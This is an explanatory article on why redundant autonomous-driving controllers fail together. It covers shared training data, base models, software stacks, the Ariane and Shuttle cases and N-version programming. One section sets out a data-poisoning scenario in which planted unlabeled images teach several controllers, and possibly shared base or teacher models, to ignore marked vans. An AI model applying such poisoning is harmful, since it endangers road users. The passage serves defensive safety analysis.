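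Next, they tried to reduce the correlation by adding a training penalty for repeating the other network's mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and made the pair almost one percentage point more accurate. A very strong penalty lowered it below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 per cent. A car would gain little from a lower correlation achieved by making each controller fail much more often.

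Voting helped more when the networks had different inputs. Each of five networks received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors, and the average correlation between them was about 0.25. The networks were right 75 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 82 per cent of the time. Independent networks would have reached about 90 per cent, so voting achieved almost half of the possible gain, compared with about an eighth for the letters.

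Gottschalk and colleagues call these results preliminary. The networks were simple, the images were tiny, and the error rates were thousands of times higher than would be acceptable in a car. The experiments show that separate training doesn't make errors independent, but the exact correlations may not apply to driving.

### Camera and lidar on real roads

Five years later, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) published counts that allow a similar calculation for real traffic, in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and noted which detectors found each of 187,544 objects in the nuScenes dataset. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

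| Distance from the car | Both detectors missed the object | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

These two detectors come close to the diversity Littlewood and Miller wanted, because they use different physical signals and have difficulty with different objects. A traffic cone is nearly six times as likely as a truck to be visible to the camera detector alone, while trucks are more often visible to lidar alone. Their errors are still positively correlated at every distance, probably because small, distant or half-hidden objects give both sensors little data. The correlation is lower at most distances than for all objects together, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, because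 part of the overall correlation comes from mixing near objects with far ones.

The detectors' errors are less correlated than those of Gottschalk and colleagues' five letter-reading networks, which supports using different sensors. With the 0.16 correlation found for nearby objects, two detectors count as about 1.7 votes. With the networks' correlation of 0.67, they would count as 1.2.

Cao and colleagues counted missed objects rather than dangerous decisions. Their test counted an object as missed even if the detector found it but drew its box in the wrong place, and many of the objects were far away or out of the car's path. A moving car also gets many more chances to detect an object as it approaches. The misses that matter for safety are the ones that remain after those chances, and measuring their correlation would require a test on the scale that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated.

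## Why do controllers trained on shared data make the same mistakes?

Gottschalk and colleagues' networks made less similar errors when they were trained on separate sets of images, so part of the overlap in their errors came from shared training data. Driving controllers learn from recorded drives, labels, simulators and older models, and developers often get these from the same few places. A mistake in any of them can end up in three controllers, even if their developers have never shared code.

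### How the same error gets into every controller

The most obvious reason is that the shared data has gaps. nuScenes, a dataset that many driving researchers use, consists of 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, according to *CoT4AD* (2025), which presents a driving model trained on it. The training portion is 700 scenes, or just under four hours of driving, and is unlikely to include a moose or a burst water main. Three controllers trained on it all lack the same examples, so scenes that are hard for one are likely to be hard for the other two.

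Labels can also be wrong in a consistent way. If labellers follow a rule to skip anyone who is more than half hidden, every controller trained on their labels learns to treat a pair of legs behind a parked van as background. Random errors do less damage because they aren't all wrong in the same way. Automatic labelling, which is now common, avoids some random errors but repeats any systematic one across the whole dataset. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving models that combine camera images with language, lists at least twelve language datasets in which some or all of the labels were generated automatically.

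To build a large driving network, developers usually take a base model that has already learned from a huge collection of general images and text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on driving. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, argue that every model fine-tuned from a defective base model is likely to inherit the defect. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the base model affects how often the fine-tuned models fail. They fine-tuned eight image models on four small datasets of digits, clothes, satellite pictures and everyday objects, and the base models that led to fewer errors on one dataset tended to do so on the others too. But they compared average error rates, which can't show whether two models fine-tuned from the same base fail on the same picture.

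A large model can also pass on its errors when it is used to train smaller ones. In VLM-AD, one of the systems in Hu and colleagues' survey, a vision-language model (a network that takes in pictures and text) writes an explanation and a behaviour label for each training scene, and a smaller planner learns to match them. If this teacher model mistakes a flooded underpass for a clear road, every planner trained on its output may learn to drive into the water. The teacher is not installed in the car, so an engineer comparing the software of three controllers would not see that they shared one.

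Simulators also omit some situations. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, runs in the CARLA simulator and supplies 1,000 short clips, of which developers typically use 950 for training. If pedestrians in the simulator never turn back for a dropped hat, no controller trained there will learn to predict it. Testing all three controllers in the same simulator won't reveal the problem.

Finally, controllers can have the same objective. Many learn by imitating recorded human drivers. If those drivers usually passed parked ice-cream vans without slowing down, all three controllers will learn to do the same, even though all three detect the van. Others learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores the controller's plans and training favours the high-scoring ones. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained planners with a reward based on the score of NAVSIM, a driving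 benchmark, but gave progress a weight of 10 instead of the benchmark's 5. A reward like that may favour driving on over waiting, so if three suppliers used it, their controllers could all lean towards driving on whenever a scene was unclear.

### Which models and datasets do driving systems share?

At least a dozen of the systems in Hu and colleagues' survey use a version of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Vicuna, LLaVA and InternVL also appear repeatedly, as does CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. Two older driving networks, UniAD and VAD, are part of at least seven systems that pair a language model with a separate planner. Exceptions include Alpamayo-R1, which uses a model called Cosmos-Reason1.

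The choice of data is even narrower. Fu and colleagues, at Wuhan University and the carmaker Great Wall Motor, needed only three benchmarks (NAVSIM, nuScenes and Bench2Drive) to cover ten families of driving models from 2025 and 2026.

Most of these are research systems. A company with a large fleet can collect its own recordings, which may overlap much less with those of another such company. The risk of shared mistakes is greater for a carmaker that buys its second and third controllers from smaller suppliers, because both suppliers may have started from the same free model.

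Fu and colleagues also tested the models on poor images by adding artificial snow, blur and darkness to the camera pictures. On NAVSIM's scale of 0 to 100, every model they tested scored lower in snow than on clean images, but by very different amounts. The best version of Qwen-Drive dropped by less than 2 points, WAM-Flow by 12 and AutoVLA by almost 33. All three had scored about 90 on clean images, so a carmaker couldn't have predicted these differences from the clean scores alone. The spread is mildly encouraging for voting, since it should be possible to find controllers that don't all fail in snow. But average scores don't show whether the models went wrong in the same scenes.

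### One poisoned dataset, three controllers

Shared training data also lets an attacker target all the controllers at once. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in training data so that models trained on them behave as the attacker wants. Suppose three companies each add the same public dataset to their own recordings, and an attacker has contributed several thousand pictures to that dataset. In those pictures, vans with a yellow diamond on the back have no label. Each company's network may then learn that a yellow diamond means there is no van.

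The three controllers drive normally the rest of the time, so they pass their tests and agree with one another. When a van with a yellow diamond stops in front of the car, all three report an empty lane, and the voter approves the plan to keep going.

An attacker who poisons a shared training dataset can create a flaw in all the controllers instead of searching for one they already share. The attacker doesn't need to break into the car. Separate computers, operating systems and suppliers offer no protection, because each company produces the faulty weights itself when it trains on the poisoned data.

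An attacker could also poison a base model or a teacher model. Li and colleagues' argument about inherited defects implies that a poisoned base model could affect even controllers that share no driving data.

There is little evidence on how well planted pictures would work against several separately developed driving controllers. The companies may filter the pictures out, or add so much of their own data that the networks never learn the planted behaviour. Fine-tuning might also erase a defect in the base model. To win a two-out-of-three vote, the attacker needs the planted behaviour to survive in at least two controllers.

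Splitting the dataset among the controllers is a weak defence against planted pictures. If the pictures are spread evenly, each third of the dataset contains the same proportion of them as the whole. Splitting helps when the attacker can plant only a few pictures, since some controllers may then receive none. Otherwise the controllers need data from different sources.

### Seven detectors in one simulated town

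Nagao and Machida measured how far the errors of seven object detectors overlap. They collected 2,000 pictures from the centre camera of a car driving through Town03, one of CARLA's simulated towns, and ran each detector on them. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family (YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLO11n). The others are RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD.

Their two measures are the limits described earlier on the result of any voting rule. Error coverage, the upper limit, is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty, the lower limit, is the share that all of them get right. False alarms count as objects too, and a detector gets one right by not reporting it.

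In pairs from the YOLO family, both detectors were wrong about roughly 15 per cent of objects (a coverage of about 0.85), while FCOS and SSD were both wrong about only 7 per cent (a coverage of 0.93). The two measures together give an approximate error correlation for each pair.

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Approximate error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLO11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 0.72 |
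| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 27.5% | 0.64 |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 0.41 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 27.1% | 0.33 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 0.20 |

*Calculated from Nagao and Machida's results. The last column treats the two detectors in a pair as equally accurate.*

Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures cover each other's errors better. That holds for most pairs, but pairing YOLOv8n with SSD, which is not a YOLO model, worked no better than pairing it with another YOLO. A designer who chose SSD for its different architecture would have gained almost nothing, so designers have to measure how much the detectors' errors overlap.

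Coverage is also a flawed measure of safety because false alarms can raise it. Suppose a picture contains ten real objects and two detectors both miss the same two. Coverage is 0.8. If one detector now also reports ten objects that don't exist, the total rises to 20, and both detectors are wrong about only two of them. Coverage rises to 0.9, even though neither detector has found any more real objects. This effect may account for some of the differences in the table, and the detectors' misses, counted without false alarms, may be more correlated than the last column suggests.

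Nagao and Machida then combined the detectors by voting, adding one at a time. They measured the result by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more real objects and falls when it raises more false alarms.

| Detectors voting | Error coverage | Precision score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| and RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.580 |
| and RetinaNet | 0.932 | 0.560 |
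| and FCOS | 0.950 | 0.609 |
| and SSD | 0.956 | 0.559 |

*The two scores use different scales and can't be compared directly.*

Coverage rose with every added detector, but the vote's score improved unevenly and peaked at four detectors. The voting rule probably explains part of this. It accepted an object if at least half of the detectors reported it, so it required one out of two, two out of three, two out of four and three out of five. The score went up each time the required share fell and down each time it rose. SSD, the fifth detector, was also the least accurate, scoring 0.427 on its own.

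RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, better than all five detectors voting together. Nagao and Machida also tested all 35 possible groups of three from the seven detectors, and none matched RetinaNet alone under a two-out-of-three vote. High coverage shows that at least one detector in the group has the right answer, but the voter still has to select it.

Nagao and Machida don't state what data their detectors were trained on, but public versions of most of them were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists COCO as the training data for its FCOS, RetinaNet and SSD detectors. The training commands, in a copy kept by the software distributor Debian, also start FCOS and RetinaNet from the same pretrained image network. Ultralytics, which develops recent YOLO models, used COCO for the standard YOLOv8n and YOLO11n. If Nagao and Machida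 used these versions, at least five of their seven detectors were trained on the same photographs. Their experiment would then show how much a different architecture helps when the training data are the same, but not how much separate data would add.

The shared starting network may have made some detectors' errors more alike. Of the six detectors paired with FCOS, RetinaNet has the errors most correlated with FCOS's, at about 0.4. This is only weak evidence, because the two detectors also have similar designs.

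### Do models from different families fail separately?

Two studies from 2026 looked at much larger groups of models, none of which drives a car. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) gave 17 vision-language models from eight families about 37,600 questions about pictures. Models in the same family, such as the five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, share an architecture, training data and training methods. On the largest of the three question sets, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

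Choosing models from different families therefore helps, but it leaves most of the correlation in place. Eight models with a correlation of 0.53 count as 1.7 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of votes. Bugaud used another method and estimated that all 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent ones. A vote among the best models from each of the eight families was right 86.63 per cent of the time, and adding the other nine models raised this only to 86.70 per cent.

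The most accurate model was right but outvoted by the majority on 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of questions, depending on the set. Bugaud tried giving each family a single vote, so that the five Qwen2.5-VL models could no longer win by outnumbering the others. The vote then got about a fifth to a quarter of those questions right. But the change also gave weak families more influence, and overall accuracy fell slightly on two of the three sets. A voter that corrects for shared origins still has to account for each model's accuracy.

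A model's family name is only a rough guide to how it will fail, and a carmaker may not know what model a supplier's controller started from. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict language models' shared failures from their outputs alone. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, much as a zip program would. Two answers that follow similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The researchers corrected for the answers' length and the characters in them, so the result reflected how each model arranges its text.

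Pairs of models that differed more on this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. The link was modest (a correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning), but it had the same direction on all ten. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held this measure fixed.

Tieman and Markou then searched all 501,942 possible groups of five and picked the 200 most diverse. Under a majority vote, these gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Searching every group of existing models therefore removed only about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou suspect that there is little diversity to find, because developers' training data and methods have converged. When they required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups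 were no more reliable on the questions they answered, and they left more questions unanswered, which in a car would be stalemates.

These results are relevant to driving because some controllers contain the same models. Qwen2.5-VL, the largest family in Bugaud's test, is also the base of several driving systems in Hu and colleagues' survey. If three suppliers each fine-tuned it, their controllers' errors would probably start out about as correlated as those of models within a family. Fine-tuning could then reduce the correlation if each supplier used its own recordings, or increase it if they all used nuScenes.

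The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to cars. On Bugaud's largest question set, the individual models were wrong 14 to 40 per cent of the time. That is far too often for a car, and a correlation measured on common errors may not hold for rare ones. The models also answered each question from a single still picture, whereas a car gets many successive views of an object, often from lidar as well as cameras.

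Fu and colleagues scored several driving models on the same 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. A more direct test could use those scores to count how often two of the models fail in the same scene. That would give an error correlation for complete planners, which is closer to what designers of a voting system need to know.

### Which remedies work?

Using different types of sensor is the best-supported way to reduce shared mistakes, since Cao and colleagues found only a moderate error correlation between camera and lidar on real roads. The benefit depends on the controllers not sharing their most important sensor. Li and colleagues built eight models to predict house prices and withheld a different piece of information from each. Their errors stayed moderately to strongly correlated, especially among those that still had the most useful information, such as location and income. Similarly, three controllers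 that rely mainly on the same front camera may make correlated errors even if each has an extra sensor of its own.

Moving a camera sideways is not enough to prevent shared mistakes. Nagao and Machida ran YOLOv8n on five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres from the centre. Coverage rose from 0.81 to 0.90, but the vote's precision score fell from 0.52 to 0.37. Part of the fall comes from the test, which compared every camera's boxes with the positions of objects in the centre picture. Using different sensors also can't correct a flawed objective that the controllers share. If a camera-based controller and a lidar-based one have both learned to pass cyclists too closely, both will vote to do so.

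The value of separate training data is harder to judge. Using it made the errors of Gottschalk and colleagues' networks less correlated, but also made the networks less accurate. Dividing data among controllers can be a poor use of it. For example, suppose a situation occurs on average once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a controller handles it correctly only if its training data included it. Any given 1,000 hours of recordings then has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it.

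| Training data | Chance that no controller has learned the situation | Chance that at least two of three have not |
|---|---|---|
| All three controllers share the same 1,000 hours | 37% | 37% |
| Each controller has its own 1,000 hours | 5% | 31% |
| All three controllers share all 3,000 hours | 5% | 5% |

*The figures are invented and assume that the situation occurs at random.*

Under a two-out-of-three vote, training each controller on separate data reduces the risk only from 37 to 31 per cent. Training all three on the pooled recordings reduces it to 5 per cent, even though they then share every remaining gap in the data. Separate data work as well as pooled data only if the car acts on a report from just one controller, as it did under the best rule in the plastic-bag example.

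This argument reverses for mistakes in the data, because a poisoned batch or a bad labelling rule reaches all three controllers if their datasets are pooled, but only one if they are separate. Carmakers could get some of both advantages by pooling the raw recordings and having separate teams label them under separately written instructions. That would protect against labelling errors, but not against scenes an attacker had staged or altered in the recordings.

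Developers can also make training data more varied. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on a mixture of clean, blurred and darkened pictures. On average, blur and darkness then lowered its score by 0.4 points instead of 2.2, and it did just as well on clean pictures as before. The benefit extended to motion blur but hardly at all to other kinds of damage, such as heavy compression. Varied training data makes each controller fail less often, but if every supplier adds the same blur and darkness, the controllers will still be weak in the same remaining conditions.

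Studies conflict on whether using different architectures makes controllers' mistakes less alike. deVadoss and Artzt recommend varying the architecture, the training data or the starting weights. Gottschalk and colleagues found that architecture and starting weights made almost no difference, while Nagao and Machida found large differences between detectors. The most likely explanation is that Gottschalk and colleagues varied small networks of similar kinds, whereas detectors such as FCOS and YOLO differ much more. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained several kinds of model on the same small photographs, two convolutional networks (a standard design for images) made strongly correlated errors, but those errors correlated only weakly with the errors of quite different methods. They used only 2,000 training pictures and did not try to make the models accurate,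 so their results are weak evidence about controllers good enough to drive. A different architecture is worth trying, but a carmaker should rely on it only after measuring how often the controllers fail together.

Training controllers to disagree has the least support. Gottschalk and colleagues' penalty for repeating another network's mistakes helped a little when mild and did harm when strong. Their networks were small, and the studies described here include no comparable result for a driving controller. To penalise shared mistakes, a developer also needs the other controller's outputs during training, so suppliers would have to give up some of the separation that made their controllers different.

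## How can shared software disable every controller at once?

Controllers trained by different suppliers on different data may still depend on the same software. Each runs on a software stack, the layers from the operating system and drivers up to the AI libraries, and its developers wrote little of that stack. A fault in a shared layer can defeat the vote whether or not an attacker finds and exploits it.

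### What separate computers still have in common

The following table lists eight things that controllers on separate computers may share. The examples are invented.

| What the controllers share | One way it could stop or mislead all of them |
|---|---|
| Specification | It describes pedestrians as people who stand or walk, so no team tests its controller on someone lying in the road. |
| AI library | A new release shrinks camera images in a different way, and every detector loses small, distant objects. |
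| Compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions | It wrongly removes a check for impossible speeds as unnecessary. |
| Drivers | When a camera freezes, its driver keeps delivering the last picture, so the controllers react to a road that was empty a minute ago. |
| Operating system | It counts the milliseconds since start-up in a 32-bit number, which runs out after 49.7 days. Computers that started together crash together. |
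| Clock | It jumps forward by a second, and every controller rejects its sensor data as too old. |
| Map | It gives a street beside a school a speed limit of 80 km/h instead of 30. |
| Update server | It sends a damaged file to every computer, and none of them restarts. |

A software crash is easier to handle than a wrong map, because a fallback can take over if it runs on a different operating system. When a shared map gives the wrong speed limit, all the controllers keep working and agree on the wrong speed.

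Shared software can defeat a two-out-of-three vote even if only two controllers use it. If those two run on the same operating system and it crashes, the third controller can't form a majority alone. Giving only the third controller a different operating system therefore doesn't protect the vote from a crash of the system the other two share.

### Ariane 501: a backup with the same fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine started. It carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one ready to take over. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

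Both units ran a program written for the earlier Ariane 4. One step converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer format with a limited range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large for it. The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds after engine start, and the active unit followed 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

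The program had no use at that point. It aligned the units before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running after lift-off so that an interrupted countdown could be restarted quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need that feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. They had also found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent.

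The error became a disaster because the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, since the backup is then probably healthy, but here the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. The Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

A third identical unit would have failed as well. One programmed by another team might have survived, because that team could have chosen a larger number format or protected the conversion. But the specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so the second team would have lacked the same information, and it would also have had to follow the same shutdown rule. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists removing the processor shutdown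 among the planned corrections. Similarly, a driving controller could keep reporting the objects it can still detect, with a warning that its output is less reliable.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024). The computers belonged to different organisations and did different jobs, but they all ran Windows and the same CrowdStrike program.

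CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new feature for detecting attacks, which was defined as having 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because the test files and the first released files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The file released on 19 July required a specific value, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and went past the end. Because this code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer instead of one program.

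CrowdStrike's tool for checking files before release also assumed 21 inputs and approved the file. The company now uses staged rollouts, which send an update to a small group of machines first, but it did not do so with this file.

The file contained configuration data, not program code. Cars also receive such data, including maps, and a carmaker that tests new code thoroughly may be less careful with a new map. In a car with voting controllers, the carmaker could also stage the rollout within each vehicle by updating one controller, letting the car drive for a week, and then updating the other two. If the new file crashes the first controller, the other two can still form a majority.

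With a staged rollout, controllers running different versions will probably disagree more often, and the last controller updated has to wait for its security fixes. A staged rollout also catches only faults that appear quickly. The mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs had been in deployed software since February, and a week of driving would not reveal a counter that runs out after 49.7 days.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

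NASA's Space Shuttle had five identical computers. In critical phases of flight, four of them ran the same software. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* explains that four was the minimum because three had to be left to vote after one failed (Garman, 1981). The original design had no backup for these four. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* says that engineers reconsidered this partly because a software error could affect all four at once. From 1976, they planned to run a separately written program on the fifth computer.

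IBM wrote the main software, and Rockwell wrote the backup, with its own operating system. According to Garman, the two programs still shared requirements, a programming language, a compiler and a type of computer. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that Intermetrics later checked both programs as an independent reviewer, and Intermetrics had also supplied the language and compiler.

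The fifth computer, a backup, delayed the Shuttle's first launch. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, it failed to synchronise with the four main computers. About a year earlier, programmers had lengthened a delay in a start-up routine. This created a 1 in 67 chance that the first computer switched on would miscalculate its start time, making nearly all the main software's tasks run one cycle late. The few tasks that still ran on time then appeared to the backup to be a cycle early. The backup was designed to ignore any connection on which data arrived unexpectedly, because a failing main system might send it bad data. It therefore stopped reading data from two of the four sets of sensors and controls. Restarting the computers solved the problem, and the Shuttle flew two days later.

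Garman writes that this bug did not threaten the flight. The launch was delayed because two differently designed systems had to work together. Engineers on the project still disagreed about whether the backup made the Shuttle more reliable overall, since it also made the system more complex.

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a simulator session on 30 September 1981 in which a crew practised an emergency landing in Spain after losing all three main engines. The third engine failed about a second after the second, which restarted a routine before it had finished. One of the routine's variables still had an invalid value, which sent the computers into unrelated code and then into an endless loop. All four froze because they were running the same code. After ten seconds, the crew switched to the fifth computer, the backup, which worked. The same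 fault had been in the software on the shuttle's first flight, five months earlier.

The backup could not have rescued the crew from every error. Orr lists another fault, which IBM found in March 1986, after it had been present on 24 flights. In certain emergencies, the fault would have left the steering jets with no path for their fuel, and switching to the backup would not have restored one. Similarly, a car's fallback can't help if the main controller has already driven too close to an obstacle to stop.

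The astronauts also decided when to switch. A driverless car needs software to make that decision, so every controller depends on that software.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The Shuttle's backup shows that separately written software can survive an error that stops the main software. How often this happens depends on whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

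Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each student wrote a program that examined simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

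Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in slightly less than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, that would have happened in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repeat. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

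Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in every case where the second did.

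Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. Distance between the teams didn't prevent them, since every shared fault in their preliminary analysis occurred at both universities. The student with the most real-time programming experience also shared several faults with others.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Chen, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the main objections. The critics called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they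 had found only one identical pair among 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because a voter compares outputs. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Their specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so it allowed less diversity among the programs than the short specification in the disputed experiment.

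The best evidence on the disputed point came from a separate experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran 20 programs on 921,000 cases. The programmers had followed a method much closer to the one the critics recommended, but the programs' failures were again not independent.

The critics were right that students writing short programs are a poor model of industry, but their own experiments had the same weakness. Both sides could also cite the size of the benefit. In the NASA experiment, single programs failed in 0.6 per cent of cases on average, and votes among three failed in 0.02 per cent, one-thirtieth as often. Knight and Leveson never claimed that the method was useless, but they objected to safety calculations that assume independence, especially for airliners, where the target is at most one critical failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in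 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such a low failure rate.

### AI coding tools as a common author

Suppose three suppliers work in different countries and never exchange code, but all use the same AI coding tool to write much of their software. If the tool gets a geometric calculation wrong, it may repeat the mistake for each supplier. If the suppliers also use the tool to write their tests, the tests could contain the same mistake as the code. Choosing different tools may not fully solve this, because their developers probably trained them on much of the same public code.

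Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the anti-missile program, and 48 of these passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million cases, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

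One mistake caused most of the overlap. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several of the coding tools.

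Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, but few groups were near that average. The published counts almost exactly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of those 18 would then fail on all 419, and almost every other group would never fail. If so, three programs picked at random would have a 31 per cent chance of failing on all 419. The chance of no observed failures rises only from 56 per cent with one program to 68 per cent with three.

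Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and held votes among the rest. A program or voting group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for three-program votes and 0.91 for five-program votes. The five-program votes achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95.

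Changing the model helped most, changing the programming language helped less, and rewording the instructions made hardly any difference. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Even the most reliable pairing of models scored 0.97 with voting, slightly below the 0.98 that the better of the two scored without it.

Failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. A carmaker that compared the programs only by which tests they failed might wrongly conclude that they were diverse.

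The exact percentages may not apply to today's best coding models, because Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest ones available. They found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so better models may make voting more useful. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on unusual inputs. A carmaker could therefore require its suppliers to use different coding models and then check whether the vote does better than the best single program.

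### What ISO 26262 requires

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker can split a demanding safety requirement between two lower-rated channels only if they are sufficiently independent. Even if the channels run on separate computers, the designers must carry out a dependent-failure analysis, which covers common-mode failures (called common cause failures in the standard) and cascading failures. In a cascading failure, one channel's fault brings down another, for example when a broken controller floods a shared network with messages. Two channels are independent under the standard only if neither kind of failure could lead to the violation of a safety requirement.

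In this analysis, engineers list everything that connects the channels, such as shared power supplies, shared inputs, identical parts and a common development process. For each connection, they consider whether a realistic cause could make both channels fail. If so, they must prevent it or limit its effects, and show that the measure works. Two copies of one program, like those Stoffel ran, generally don't count as independent with respect to faults in that program.

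Engineers looking for shared components should easily find a shared operating system, because every supplier's component list includes it. A coding tool that all three suppliers used, or a shared teacher model, may not be on any of the lists, so the engineers have to ask about both specifically.

The standard also doesn't require a measured error correlation. This is understandable, since demonstrating a very low one could take billions of kilometres of driving. But it means two channels can pass the analysis while nobody knows how often they fail together. *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance for carmakers by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, advises against assuming independence and recommends using experimental data on correlation where possible. It also suggests varying the machine-learning tools, model designs and training data, and keeping the testers separate from the developers.

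ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. If a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian because its training data were poor, the problem falls mainly under a companion standard, ISO 21448. A carmaker needs to look for shared causes of failure under both standards.

### The cost of a second stack

Little public information exists on what a second driving stack costs. Shape of Code gives the usual rule that N independently written programs cost about N times as much as one. Upkeep adds to this for as long as the cars are on the road. The National Research Council found that the Shuttle's software had a major update about once a year and that each took up to 28 months to develop, so work on several overlapped. IBM and Rockwell each needed separate groups for requirements, programming and testing.

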